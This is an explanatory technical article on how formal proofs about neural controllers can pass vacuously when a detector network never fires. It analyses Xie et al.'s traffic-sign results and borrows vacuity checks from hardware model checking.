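# Checking that a neural detector can fire before trusting a property that depends on it

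## How a property with a neural detector can hold without testing the controller

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set. A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a camera image, and outputs other numbers, such as a steering angle or an acceleration. Engineers usually test a network by running it on a finite collection of recorded inputs and counting the mistakes, but a proof can cover a continuous range of inputs, including ones that nobody recorded. Programs that search for such proofs are called verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between thirteen of them.

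Many safety requirements are conditional. For example, a self-driving car must not accelerate if there is a stop sign ahead, but it may accelerate on an open road. To prove such a requirement, a verifier needs both the condition and the restriction in mathematical form. "Must not accelerate" is easy to express as an acceleration of zero or less. "There is a stop sign ahead" is much harder, so researchers use a second neural network, the *detector*, to represent it. The detector outputs a score and *fires* when the score reaches a set *threshold*. The network that drives the car is the *controller*. The property to prove is that whenever the detector fires, the controller does not accelerate. The *verified region* is the set of inputs over which the verifier must prove this.

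If the detector never fires in the verified region, the property does not constrain the controller there, and a verifier will prove the property even for a controller that accelerates at every input. Such a detector is a *silent detector*, and the proof is a case of *vacuous satisfaction*, meaning that the property holds although part of it makes no difference to the result.

### Why a network stands in for "stop sign"

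Some properties need no detector. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, concerns networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a property that forbids the network from advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The network has only five inputs, which are measurements such as distance, angle and speed, so an engineer can define "directly ahead and approaching" in a few lines by giving a range of permitted values for each.

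Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, consider the requirement that a car slow down as soon as a stop sign appears in front of it. Because a camera image contains only pixel values, a formula for "stop sign" would have to describe, pixel by pixel, every position, shape, angle and colour the sign could have. They add that if anyone could write such a formula, nobody would need machine learning to recognise stop signs.

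Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, had faced the same problem with a network from the carmaker Audi that computes the next point a car should steer towards. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right, but they judged it "practically impossible" to describe a right-hand bend as constraints on pixels. So they trained a small classifier to recognise one from the values that the steering network computes in one of its last layers. Because the classifier reads these values instead of the image, the verifier can leave out the millions of pixels and most of the network. It then searches for a case in which the classifier reports a right-hand bend and the steering network's output is far left.

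Xie and colleagues turned this into a general method. They call any network that stands for a concept inside a property a *specification network*. In their example property, if network *g* detects a stop sign, network *f* must output "decelerate". They suggest that developers can train their own specification networks, research groups can share them in public collections, and regulators can issue them as references. Developers who train their own should use different data from the controller's, and preferably a different architecture, so that the two networks do not make the same errors.

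Xie and colleagues also write a property about a concept that isn't an object: whether an input resembles the training data. They check this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. A small rebuilding error marks an input as familiar, and the property requires good behaviour only on familiar inputs. This condition also depends on a neural network's output, so the property has the same loophole as the stop-sign property.

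Other researchers let developers write the condition in words and use a model to recognize what each word describes. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduces a specification language with a predicate for "this image contains this concept". One example specifies that when a classifier predicts "truck", the concept of wheels should be more strongly present in the image than the concept of ears. *RBT4DNN* (2025), which is about testing rather than proof, builds its conditions from a glossary of visible features such as "has feathers".

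In all these cases, the verifier checks a property about a model's output. Whether that property is also about stop signs, bends or feathers depends on how well the model recognises them.

### The property and the search for a counterexample

Write *R* for the verified region, *x* for an input, *d*(*x*) for the detector's score, *t* for the threshold and *a*(*x*) for the acceleration that the controller outputs. The property is then:

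> for all *x* in *R*, *d*(*x*) ≥ *t* implies *a*(*x*) ≤ 0

The part before "implies" is the *antecedent*, and the part after it is the *consequent*. The words "for all *x* in *R*" mean that the conditional must be true at every input in the region.

A verifier tries to determine whether *R* contains a *counterexample*, an input *x* with *d*(*x*) ≥ *t* and *a*(*x*) > 0, on which the detector fires and the controller accelerates anyway. It cannot check the inputs one at a time because there are infinitely many. Finding one counterexample refutes the property, and showing that none exists proves it.

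Xie and colleagues show how to encode this question for a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of equations and inequalities. Every neuron in the detector and the controller becomes a variable, and an equation relates it to the neurons in the previous layer. The solver receives these equations, the limits of the region, and the two conditions that define a counterexample. Nothing in this input marks the detector as the part that gives the property its meaning.

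Verifiers report the outcome as SAT (satisfiable) or UNSAT (unsatisfiable). *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that SAT means the tool found an input meeting all the conditions, which is a counterexample, and UNSAT means no such input exists, so the property is valid. The verification competition follows the same convention. Ladner and colleagues describe its specification files as definitions of counterexamples.

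VNN-LIB is the standard file format for these questions. Its first version could refer to only one network at a time, so users had to merge a detector and a controller into one model before verification. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out a new version that lets one file declare several networks. For the stop-sign property, the file would declare the detector and the controller, set their inputs equal, confine those inputs to *R*, and assert *d*(*x*) ≥ *t* and *a*(*x*) > 0. A solver then decides whether any input satisfies all the assertions.

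The answer can be UNSAT for different reasons. The region may contain some inputs that make the detector fire and others that make the controller accelerate, but none that do both. Engineers hope for this result because it means the controller does not accelerate when the detector fires. But the answer is also UNSAT if no input in the region makes the detector fire, whatever the controller does, or if the controller never accelerates in the region, whatever the detector does. The engineer cannot tell from the answer alone which case has occurred.

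Checking that the property's stated precondition can be met does not help either. In the notation of Xie and colleagues, the stop-sign property's precondition requires only that both networks receive the same image, and the detector's "yes" appears in the postcondition. Some image will therefore always meet the precondition, even if the detector outputs "no" for every image.

### The truth table

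The loophole comes from the meaning that logic gives to "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* gives the standard rule: "if A, then B" is false when A is true and B is false, and true in all other cases. Applied to a single input, the rule gives four possibilities:

| Does the detector fire? | Does the controller accelerate? | The property at this input |
|---|---|---|
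| Yes | No | True |
| Yes | Yes | False |
| No | No | True |
| No | Yes | True |

The property has to hold in the last row, because otherwise it would forbid a car from accelerating on an open road with no sign in view. The problem arises only when every input in the region falls into the last two rows. The conditional is then true for the whole region, whatever the controller does. In the same way, "every fire extinguisher in this building has passed inspection" is true of a building that has no fire extinguishers.

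The rule also explains the verifier's method. "If A, then B" is equivalent to "not (A and not B)". If A is "the detector fires" and B is "the controller does not accelerate", a counterexample is a case where the detector fires and the controller accelerates. The verifier searches only for such cases, which are the second row of the table.

The proof leaves out inputs on which the detector does not fire, and some of these may show real stop signs. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an input has the feature in question but the classifier misses it, and they conclude that a proof supports the safety claim only with probability 1 − γ. That probability can be high even if the detector never fires. Suppose 2 images in 100 contain a stop sign and the detector misses them all. Then γ is 0.02 and 1 − γ is 98 per cent, although the proof covers no images of stop signs.

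Their own procedure guards against this extreme case if the classifier makes no mistakes on its training data, which they assume at first. They draw the verified region around the values that the training images produce, so the region includes the values from images of right-hand bends, and the classifier fires on those. If the region is drawn another way, such as by setting a range of permitted values for each input, a detector that scores perfectly on its training data may still never fire within it.

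### Why only passed properties need the check

By definition, a counterexample satisfies *d*(*x*) ≥ *t*. So whenever a verifier refutes the property, it has also found an input in the region that makes the detector fire. Such an input is a *witness*, and it proves that the detector is not silent. The detector can therefore be silent only if the property holds.

Specialists in model checking, the older field that verifies hardware and software designs, know this imbalance. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003) points out that a failed check usually comes with a counterexample, whereas most tools provide no witness when a check succeeds. Engineers study the failure but tend to accept the success without examining it. Some tools now add a check for successes. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) describes MELA,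 a program that checks, for each satisfied "if-then" requirement, whether the system can ever reach a state in which the "if" part is true. An UNSAT answer from a neural network verifier doesn't show whether the "if" part can be true, so the user has to check that separately. When Xie and colleagues proved a property about traffic signs for all the networks they tried, they attributed the result to the low resolution of the images and did not report whether the detectors could fire.

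The verifier may instead run out of time or return "unknown", which leaves open both whether the property holds and whether the detector can fire.

A reported counterexample may not be a reliable witness that the detector can fire, because rounding can make a verifier and the program that runs the network compute slightly different scores for the same input. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers of the 2026 competition reran each reported counterexample on a fixed reference program. They required the input to lie exactly within the region, but did not penalise a tool if the outputs missed their limits by up to 0.0001. The detector's score is an output, so an accepted counterexample could have a score just below the threshold. Running the detector on the reported input is a quick way to check.

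### A two-input example

Real detectors have too many inputs to follow by hand, but a detector with two inputs can show the same behaviour. Let two numbers, *x*1 and *x*2, each between 0 and 1, take the place of the camera image. It may help to picture *x*1 as how red the object ahead is, and *x*2 as how closely its outline matches an octagon. Genuine stop signs are the inputs with both numbers at 0.8 or more. The detector is:

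> *d* = ReLU(*x*1 + *x*2 − 1) + ReLU(*x*1 − *x*2)

ReLU (rectified linear unit), a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The detector fires when *d* is 0.8 or more.

The first term grows when both inputs are high, as they are for a stop sign. The second term grows when the object is redder than it is octagonal, and represents the kind of pattern a network can learn in training even though it doesn't indicate a stop sign. At the clearest possible sign, (1, 1), the score is 1 + 0 = 1, so the detector fires. At (0.7, 0.7), the score is 0.4 + 0 = 0.4, so it doesn't fire.

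There are three regions to verify. In *R*1 = [0, 0.7]², both inputs range from 0 to 0.7, and there are no genuine signs. *R*2 = [0, 0.85]² contains a few genuine signs. *R*3 = [0, 1]² covers every possible input, so it contains them all.

The acceleration *a* comes from one of four controllers:

| Controller | Acceleration *a* | Behaviour | *a* at genuine signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K*1 | 0.5 | always accelerates | 0.5 |
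| *K*2 | 0.5 − *x*1 | brakes when *x*1 is above 0.5 | −0.5 to −0.3 |
| *K*3 | *x*2 − 0.5 | accelerates when *x*2 is above 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| *K*4 | −0.1 | always brakes gently | −0.1 |

*K*1 and *K*3 accelerate at every genuine sign, so a useful verification should reject both. *K*2 and *K*4 brake at every genuine sign, but *K*4 also brakes everywhere else, so a car under its control would never get going.

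To check *K*1 on *R*1, the verifier looks for an input in *R*1 with *d* ≥ 0.8 and *a* > 0. Every input meets the second condition because *K*1 always accelerates. But the detector's highest score on *R*1 is 0.7, at the corner (0.7, 0), where the first term is 0 and the second is 0.7, so no input meets the first condition. The search therefore ends in UNSAT, and *K*1 passes a property that was meant to stop cars from accelerating at stop signs. The other three controllers also pass on *R*1, as would any other controller.

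*K*1 now fails on *R*2, although both networks are unchanged. *R*2 is larger and includes the point (0.85, 0), where the detector's score is 0 + 0.85 = 0.85. That score is above the threshold and *K*1 outputs 0.5, so the point is a counterexample. *K*1 also fails on *R*3, which contains the same point.

The counterexample, (0.85, 0), proves that the detector can fire on *R*2. But this input is a very red object that is not at all octagonal, so it is not a stop sign. *K*1's failure therefore doesn't show whether the detector fires on any genuine stop sign in *R*2, that is, any input with both numbers between 0.8 and 0.85.

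## A traffic-sign property that was proved, probably because the detector never fired

In 2022 Xie and colleagues tried their method on 2,200 verification tasks. The verifier found a proof in only 50 of them, all about German traffic signs. The researchers first attributed these proofs to the low resolution of the images. In a version of the paper a few months later, they wrote that they believed the detectors had failed to recognise the signs, which would make the proofs vacuous.

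### How the property is written

Xie and colleagues write their properties in NESAL (Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language). Its layout comes from Hoare logic, a system for reasoning about programs that places one condition before a piece of code and another after it. A NESAL property has three parts:

> {precondition} assignments {postcondition}

The precondition restricts the inputs. Each assignment, such as *y*1 ← *f*(*x*), runs a network on an input and stores the result. The postcondition states what must be true of the inputs and outputs. The property holds if every input that satisfies the precondition leads to outputs that satisfy the postcondition. A property can include several networks and several runs of the same network. For example, an engineer can state that small changes to an image do not alter a classifier's answer by running the classifier on the original and on a nearby image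 and requiring the two answers to match.

The traffic-sign proofs concern a property that the authors call P1. In words, it is "if the input image is of class *c*, then *f* outputs *c*". In NESAL it becomes:

> {true} *y*1 ← *f*(*x*), *y*2 ← *g*(*x*) {if *y*2 = 1, then the highest score in *y*1 is the one for class *c*}

Here the controller's place is taken by *f*, a classifier that sorts images into many classes and does not drive anything. The detector *g* was trained to recognise only class *c*, and it outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

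As with the stop-sign property, the formula depends on the detector's answer and not on what the image shows, which the authors acknowledge in a footnote. Every input satisfies the precondition "true", so the verified region, as written, contains all possible images, including random noise and pixel values that no camera could produce.

### One query for the solver

The solver receives both networks as equations, and the first term of the two-input detector, ReLU(*x*1 + *x*2 − 1), shows what these look like for a single neuron. The translation introduces a helper variable *Y* for the sum and a variable *X* for the neuron's output:

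> *Y* = *x*1 + *x*2 − 1; if *Y* ≤ 0 then *X* = 0; if *Y* > 0 then *X* = *Y*

Xie and colleagues do the same for every neuron in *f* and *g* and join all the results with "and". Working through the layers in order, they argue that any solution of the combined formula gives each neuron exactly the value it would have if the network ran on that input. The solver then looks for a violation of P1, which is a solution of:

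> the equations for *f*, and the equations for *g*, and *y*2 = 1, and the highest score in *y*1 is not the one for class *c*

P1 holds if the negated condition has no solution. Theorem 1 is printed the wrong way round, with a network satisfying the property if and only if the negated condition is "satisfiable". That word should be "unsatisfiable". The theorem's next sentence correctly states that a solution of the negated condition violates the property, which contradicts the first. The correct rule also appears earlier in the same paper and in *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024), a later work with one author in common. A tool built from the theorem as printed would report failures as proofs. The error does not seem to have affected the experiments, since the paper includes images that the solver returned as counterexamples.

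They built the solver by adapting Marabou, an open-source verifier, and called it NSV (Neuro-Symbolic Verifier). They extended Marabou's input language to accept several networks and NESAL properties, made it record which network each variable belongs to, and changed its reports so that a counterexample could cover more than one network. They left the core of Marabou mostly unchanged. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes its search procedure as sound and complete for networks of this kind. Given enough time, such a *complete verifier* either finds a solution or proves that there is none.

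### Results on digits and traffic signs

Xie and colleagues checked P1 on two public image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), using the first ten of GTSRB's 43 types of road sign. They trained one classifier and one detector for each digit or sign type, and did this five times with new networks. This gave 50 checks of P1 on each collection, each with a 30-minute time limit.

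| | MNIST digits | GTSRB traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each input | 784 | 256 (16 × 16 pixels) |
| Classes that *f* distinguishes | 10 | 43 |
| Hidden layers of *f* | 3 layers of 10 neurons | 3 layers of 12 neurons |
| Hidden layers of *g* | 3 layers of 10 neurons | 3 layers of 5 neurons |
| Result for P1 | counterexamples and one timeout | proved every time |

On the digits, NSV found a counterexample to P1 for every network except one, where it ran out of time. Each counterexample also shows that the network's detector can fire. On the traffic signs, NSV proved P1 for every network.

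The authors had not trained the networks to satisfy P1. They also checked two other properties on both collections. One requires confident answers on images that an autoencoder classifies as familiar, and the other requires two networks to compute almost the same function. NSV found counterexamples to both in every task, so the 50 traffic-sign results for P1 are the only proofs in the evaluation. The counterexamples show that the method can find faults, but they are no evidence that it can prove a useful property.

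### Two explanations of the same result

In the March 2022 preprint of their paper, Xie and colleagues write that they believe the classifiers satisfy P1 because the traffic-sign images have relatively low resolution. In the version they published that July at IJCAI, a large AI conference, they still point to low resolution, but they believe it made P1 "vacuously true" because *g* did not detect the correct class. The experiments and results are the same in both versions.

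A reader of the preprint could take the proofs as a success for the classifiers, but according to the conference paper, the proofs may not show anything about the classifiers. Readers can easily come across the preprint's older explanation, because the conference paper omits the translation into a solver query and refers them to the preprint for it.

Both explanations are beliefs, and neither version reports checking whether *g* alone can ever answer 1, although the authors' own tool could have done so. The check would have been small, because each of the detector's 15 hidden neurons either outputs 0 or passes its sum on unchanged. That gives at most 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations, and the detector is a linear function within each one.

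The conference explanation also omits a step. A detector that misses every real sign of class *c* may still fire on something else, such as a pattern of noise. The region as written includes all such patterns, so P1 is vacuously true only if the detector fires on none of them.

### What the sizes of the networks imply

The layer sizes in the table let us fill in that step, provided the verifier searched the unlimited region that the precondition "true" describes.

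The first layer of a network computes one weighted sum of the pixel values for each neuron, and the later layers use only those sums. In the traffic-sign networks, *g* computes 5 sums and *f* computes 12. If some input *u* makes the detector fire, and the classifier gives an answer other than *c* on some input *v*, then any input *x* with the same 5 sums in *g* as *u* and the same 12 sums in *f* as *v* would do both. Finding *x* means solving 17 linear equations with 256 unknowns, one for each pixel. A solution exists unless some combination of the detector's weights exactly equals a combination of the classifier's weights, which is very unlikely in networks trained separately.

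The detector computes the same thing on the input *x* as on *u*, so it fires. The classifier computes the same thing on *x* as on *v*, so it does not output *c*, and *x* is therefore a counterexample to P1.

So P1 can hold over unlimited inputs only if *u* does not exist, meaning the detector never fires, or if *v* does not exist, meaning the classifier outputs *c* for every possible image. The second case cannot plausibly account for all the proofs, and detectors that never fire are a much better explanation. A classifier that ignores its input would probably output one of the most common signs regardless of which type *c* was being checked, but P1 passed for ten different types.

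The same reasoning applies to the digits, where there are 20 equations and 784 unknowns. If a digit detector can fire and its classifier does not give every input the same answer, P1 should fail, and it did fail in every check that finished. Over unlimited inputs, networks of these sizes had practically no chance of passing P1 as intended, so a pass was itself a warning sign.

### What an ordinary test would have shown

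A detector that never fires has zero *recall* (the share of real examples that it detects) on its own test images. Neither version of the paper reports the detectors' recall, but anyone with the networks and the test images can measure it in minutes.

Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, would not have revealed the problem. GTSRB has 12,630 test images, an average of about 294 for each of its 43 sign types. A detector that always answers "no" for a type with 294 images is wrong on those and right on all the others, so its accuracy is almost 98 per cent.

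If the detector fires on a test image in the verified region, that proves it can fire there. But the test can't prove that the detector never fires, because it may still fire on an input that wasn't tested.

Low resolution is also a doubtful explanation for zero recall. Abu Zaid and colleagues trained classifiers on digits of only 10 × 10 pixels and reached around 90 per cent accuracy. The comparison is loose because traffic signs are harder to tell apart than digits. The traffic-sign detectors also had half as many neurons per layer as the digit detectors, and each had to find one type among 43 instead of one among 10. The experiment changed all these conditions together, so it cannot show which mattered.

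### Other possible causes

The argument from network sizes fails if the verifier searched a smaller region than the written property covers. Marabou lets users set bounds on variables, and neither version of the paper states whether the authors bounded the pixel values. If they did, the input *x* might need pixels darker than black or brighter than white, and the search would have excluded it. A genuine proof would then be possible, but 50 proofs out of 50 would still be surprising, because nobody had trained the networks for the purpose and every digit network that the tool finished checking had failed.

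The search bounds could also keep a good detector from firing. Suppose the detectors were trained on pixel values from 0 to 255, but the search covered only values from 0 to 1. Every image searched would be almost black, and even a good detector might not fire on those. Recall on the test images would be high, but P1 would still be vacuous on the region searched. There is no sign that this happened, but the published description does not rule it out.

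Another possible cause is a faulty encoding of "*y*2 = 1", which could produce a condition that no input can meet. The property treats the detector's answer as a single number, 0 or 1, but the detectors have two output neurons. The obvious translation is that the "yes" neuron has the higher score, though the authors do not state this. However, the digit detectors also have two outputs, and the solver did find inputs that met the condition there, so this explanation works only if the authors encoded the two collections differently. The results also count against contradictory bounds on the traffic-sign images, because such bounds would have made every property provable, and the other two properties failed.

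Xie and colleagues published their code and experimental data on GitHub, so others can answer these questions. The scripts would show the bounds and the encoding, and a search using the detectors alone would show whether any of them can fire. Until someone reports such a check, we can only infer that the detectors never fired, though the inference is strong if the search had no bounds.

### How later work refers to the experiment

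Later authors have discussed the method more than this result. Wu and colleagues list the approach, in which one network defines the correct behaviour of another, among Marabou's successful applications. The related-work section of *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) credits Xie, Kersting and Neider with verifying more complex properties than robustness, but criticises methods of this kind for relying on solvers and being unable to handle large networks and inputs. These comments concern what the method can express and how fast it runs, neither of which depends on whether the detector fires.

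Abu Zaid and colleagues instead use a learned model to generate images from points in a simple geometric region, and the verifier checks the classifier on those images. In one experiment, they prove that a classifier labels every image generated from a chosen part of that region as "0". Every point in the region produces an image, so the proof always covers some images and does not depend on a detector firing. Whether the images look like real zeros depends on how well the model has learned to generate them.

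## What vacuity checks in model checking test, and what carries over to neural detectors

Running a solver on the detectors alone would have settled whether the traffic-sign proofs were vacuous. Engineers who verify hardware have used this kind of check since the 1990s, and its logic applies equally to neural networks. A property with one detector and one controller requires two extra verifier runs, one on each network alone. These runs can show that the detector never fires, or that the controller would satisfy the property without any detector, but not whether the detector responds to stop signs.

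### From "antecedent failure" to vacuity

A model checker checks whether a system, described as a set of states and the possible steps between them, meets its requirements. Engineers write these requirements in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. A common requirement is "every request eventually receives an acknowledgement". If the system never makes a request, this requirement holds even if the circuit that sends acknowledgements is broken.

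Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) report in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* that Beatty and Bryant (1994), who verified an existing 16-bit microprocessor in *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology*, called this problem "antecedent failure". The name fits only conditionals, whose "if" part can fail to come true. In papers from 1997 and 2001, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa defined the broader fault of vacuity, which can also occur in other kinds of formulas.

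The IBM researchers also reported that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment (the assumptions about the system's inputs). This rate comes from one company's hardware projects in the 1990s, so it is not an estimate for neural detectors. But the engineers on those projects wrote their conditions by hand, in terms of signals they knew, and still often wrote conditions that never came true.

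Beer and colleagues' efficient algorithm worked only for a restricted set of formulas. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the method to more expressive formulas in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*. *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (Purandare and Somenzi, 2002) describes all these methods as looking for a property that holds and would still hold if it were stricter.

### The replacement test

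To define vacuity exactly, take a system *M*, a formula φ and a part ψ of that formula, which logicians call a *subformula*. Write φ[ψ ← *x*] for the formula with *x* in place of ψ. Then:

A subformula ψ *does not affect* φ in a model *M* if replacing ψ with any formula *x* never changes whether *M* satisfies φ. *M* satisfies φ *vacuously* if *M* satisfies φ and some subformula ψ of φ does not affect φ in *M*.

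There are infinitely many formulas, so nobody can try every *x*. But if ψ occurs only once in a formula that holds, trying one replacement is enough, and the *polarity* of ψ determines which one. A subformula has positive polarity if it is under an even number of negations (including zero) and negative polarity if the number is odd.

Making a positive subformula true in more situations can turn the whole formula from false to true, but never from true to false. The constant "false" is true in no situation, so if the formula still holds with "false" in place of a positive subformula, it holds with any replacement, and the subformula does not affect whether the formula holds. Making a negative subformula true in more situations can only turn the formula from true to false, so the replacement to test is "true".

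In the request example, "eventually receives an acknowledgement" is positive. Replacing it with "false" gives "every request leads to something impossible", which can hold only if the system never makes a request. If the model checker proves this stricter formula, the original pass was vacuous. If it refutes the formula, its counterexample is a run of the system that contains a request and, because the original requirement holds, the acknowledgement too. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004) call such a run an "interesting witness" and recommend checking for vacuity every time a model checker is used.

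The test takes little computation compared with the original verification. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) restates Kupferman and Vardi's bound that a full vacuity check takes time at most proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the time needed to check one formula of that length. In practice, the engineer runs the model checker once more for each subformula they want to test.

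### Two checks for "D implies S"

Let *D* stand for "the detector fires" (*d*(*x*) ≥ *t*) and *S* for "the controller does not accelerate" (*a*(*x*) ≤ 0). The stop-sign property is that *D* implies *S* for all *x* in the verified region *R*. Since "*D* implies *S*" means "not *D*, or *S*", *D* has negative polarity and *S* has positive polarity.

Replacing *S* with "false" leaves a statement about the detector:

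> for all *x* in *R*, *d*(*x*) < *t*

If the verifier proves this, the detector is silent. This is the *detector-only check*.

Replacing *D* with "true" leaves a statement about the controller:

> for all *x* in *R*, *a*(*x*) ≤ 0

If the verifier proves this in the *controller-only check*, the controller never accelerates in the region, so the detector is irrelevant to the result.

Neither check needs new software. The original query asks for an input with *d*(*x*) ≥ *t* and *a*(*x*) > 0. Deleting the condition on *a* gives the detector-only check, and deleting the condition on *d* gives the controller-only check, so each check needs only one of the two networks. UNSAT on the original query means that the property holds, but UNSAT on the detector-only check means that the detector never fires. If the detector-only check returns SAT, it also returns a witness, which is an input on which the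 detector fires.

The two-input example shows the possible combinations. All the cases in this table pass the original property:

| Controller and region | Can the detector fire? | Can the controller accelerate? | Reason for the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K*1 on *R*1 | No | Yes, everywhere | The detector is silent |
| *K*4 on *R*1 | No | No | Either fact is enough |
| *K*4 on *R*2 | Yes, at (0.85, 0) | No | The controller always brakes |
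| *K*2 on *R*2 | Yes, at (0.85, 0) | Yes, at (0, 0) | The two never happen together |

*K*2 on *R*2 is the kind of pass engineers want from a conditional property. At the witness (0.85, 0), *K*2 outputs 0.5 − 0.85 = −0.35, so it brakes.

*K*1 on *R*1 and *K*4 on *R*2 are both vacuous by the formal definition. The proof for *K*1 gives no information about how the controller behaves. But the proof for *K*4 rests on the fact that the car never accelerates anywhere in *R*2, which is stronger than what the engineer asked for because it also covers any stop signs the detector misses.

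Whether the result for *K*4 is a fault depends on the region. If the region covers ordinary driving, a controller that always brakes is useless. If it contains only slight variations of one photograph of a stop sign, constant braking is correct, and the controller-only check proves safety without relying on the detector. So the IBM researchers' claim that a vacuous pass always points to a real problem is too strong here. The claim also met resistance in hardware. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes that engineers in several studies did not consider every vacuity a problem, and that under some definitions they might wait a long time for results that did not interest them. For a property with a detector, the detector-only check should come first, because a detector that never fires always defeats the purpose of the proof.

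### When the same part occurs twice

The replacement test relies on each subformula having one polarity. In the requirement "whenever the lamp is on, it is still on at the next step", the condition "the lamp is on" occurs twice, with negative polarity in the "whenever" part and positive polarity in the rest. Replacing both occurrences with "true", or both with "false", gives a statement that holds in every system, even one whose lamp goes out. The test would therefore report that the lamp's state never matters. Kupferman and Vardi's theorem about replacing a subformula with "true" and "false" needs a restriction to rule out such cases. Ankireddy and colleagues state the theorem without one, and the lamp requirement is a counterexample to their version.

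Even the definition of "does not affect" gives unstable answers when a subformula is repeated. Gurfinkel and Chechik show this with a requirement of the form "whenever *x* is true, *x* is still true at the next step". Here, *x* is originally "the lamp is on". If the lamp is always on and the system has no other signals, every condition an engineer can express about the system keeps the same value forever. The requirement then holds for every choice of *x*, so it counts as vacuous. If the system also has a clock that alternates between 0 and 1 without affecting the lamp, the requirement fails when *x* is "the clock shows 1". It is therefore no longer vacuous, although the lamp behaves as before.

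In 2003, Armoni and colleagues proposed *trace vacuity*, a definition that avoids this. They replace the subformula with an imaginary signal that may take any value at any moment. *Regular Vacuity* (2005) calls this signal a "universally quantified proposition". For the lamp, the signal could be on now and off at the next step, which breaks the requirement whether or not the system has a clock.

Gurfinkel and Chechik then found that trace vacuity is also unstable in logics that can compare alternative futures. Their definition, *bisimulation vacuity*, gives the same answer for any two systems with equivalent behaviour. In the worst case it takes much longer to check, and in the widely used logic CTL the time can grow exponentially. But the check is no harder than ordinary model checking when the system satisfies the requirement and the requirement concerns only what happens in all possible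 futures. They also prove that their definition agrees with Beer and colleagues' original one for a subformula that occurs only once.

That last result means the stop-sign property needs only the simple test, because *D* and *S* each occur once. The simple test may not work for a property that uses the detector twice. For example, an engineer might require that if the detector fires on an image *x*, it also fires on every slightly altered image *x*′. Replacing both detector conditions with "true", or both with "false", makes the requirement trivially true, as with the lamp. The test should instead replace one occurrence at a time. Replacing "the detector fires on *x*′" with "false" turns the requirement into "the detector never fires on *x*". A detector that never fires therefore satisfies the original stability requirement, a problem the detector-only check also reveals. "Checking properties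 that unfold over time" covers conditions that span a sequence of images.

### Vacuous everywhere or only here

A formula can be vacuous in every system. For example, a requirement that begins "if the signal is both on and off" has an antecedent that can never be true. Other formulas are vacuous only in a particular system, such as the request example in a system without requests. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* observes that most research concerns vacuity in a given system, and that it is less clear how to define vacuity for a set of formulas before any system exists.

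Siemens' *Formal Tech Tip*, a 2017 guide for chip designers, divides the causes of vacuity into three kinds. The property may contradict itself, usually because someone has combined a signal with its own negation after the signal changed names between parts of the design. The constraints, which are the engineer's assumptions about inputs, may exclude every case in which the antecedent is true. Or the property may not match the design. Siemens' example is checking properties written for a traffic light that goes directly from red to green against a European type that flashes yellow in between.

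All of these have counterparts in a property with a neural detector:

- The property may contradict itself. If the detector's last layer can output only numbers between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 1.2, no choice of weights and no region will make the detector fire.
- The region may exclude every input on which the detector fires. This is what happens on *R*1, since the same detector fires on *R*2 and *R*3.
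- The trained weights may keep the score below the threshold on every possible input, although another detector of the same design would fire.

An engineer can find the impossible threshold by reading the property and the design of the network. The other faults depend on millions of learned numbers, so finding them takes the detector-only check. That check returns UNSAT in every case, so it does not show which fault is present. Hardware engineers separate the causes by changing the constraints. Siemens advises them to remove all the constraints, rerun the tool and repair any property that is still vacuous, then restore the constraints and run it again. A property that becomes vacuous only in the second run conflicts with either the constraints or the design. If one constraint out of 1,000 is the cause, a divide-and-conquer search finds it in at most 15 runs.

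### Checks built into existing tools

Siemens' hardware verifier, Questa PropCheck, flags vacuous properties soon after the analysis starts. With software verifiers, the user may have to turn this check on. One example is the Certora Prover, which verifies smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). According to Certora's documentation page *Vacuity*, the Prover marks a vacuous rule as verified by default, but a setting called "rule sanity" makes it look for such rules.

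The page illustrates the fault with rules that end in `assert false`, an assertion that nothing can satisfy. One rule requires both that *x* be greater than *y* and that *y* be greater than *x*. No values meet both requirements, so the Prover reports success without reaching the assertion. A user can do the replacement test by hand in the same way, by writing "false" as the conclusion and checking whether the rule still passes.

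Another of Certora's examples is closer to a silent detector, because each line looks reasonable. The rule requires an amount larger than a user's balance and then calls a function that subtracts the amount from the balance. The contract cancels the operation because the result would be negative. By default, the Prover ignores all cancelled operations, which leaves no cases to check, so `assert false` passes again. The contradiction arises only when the rule is combined with the program and the tool's default, just as *K*1's pass on *R*1 comes from the detector's weights combined with the limits of the region. Certora corrects the rule by including cancelled operations and asserting that the contract always cancels this one, which the Prover then verifies properly.

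### Specifications written by language models

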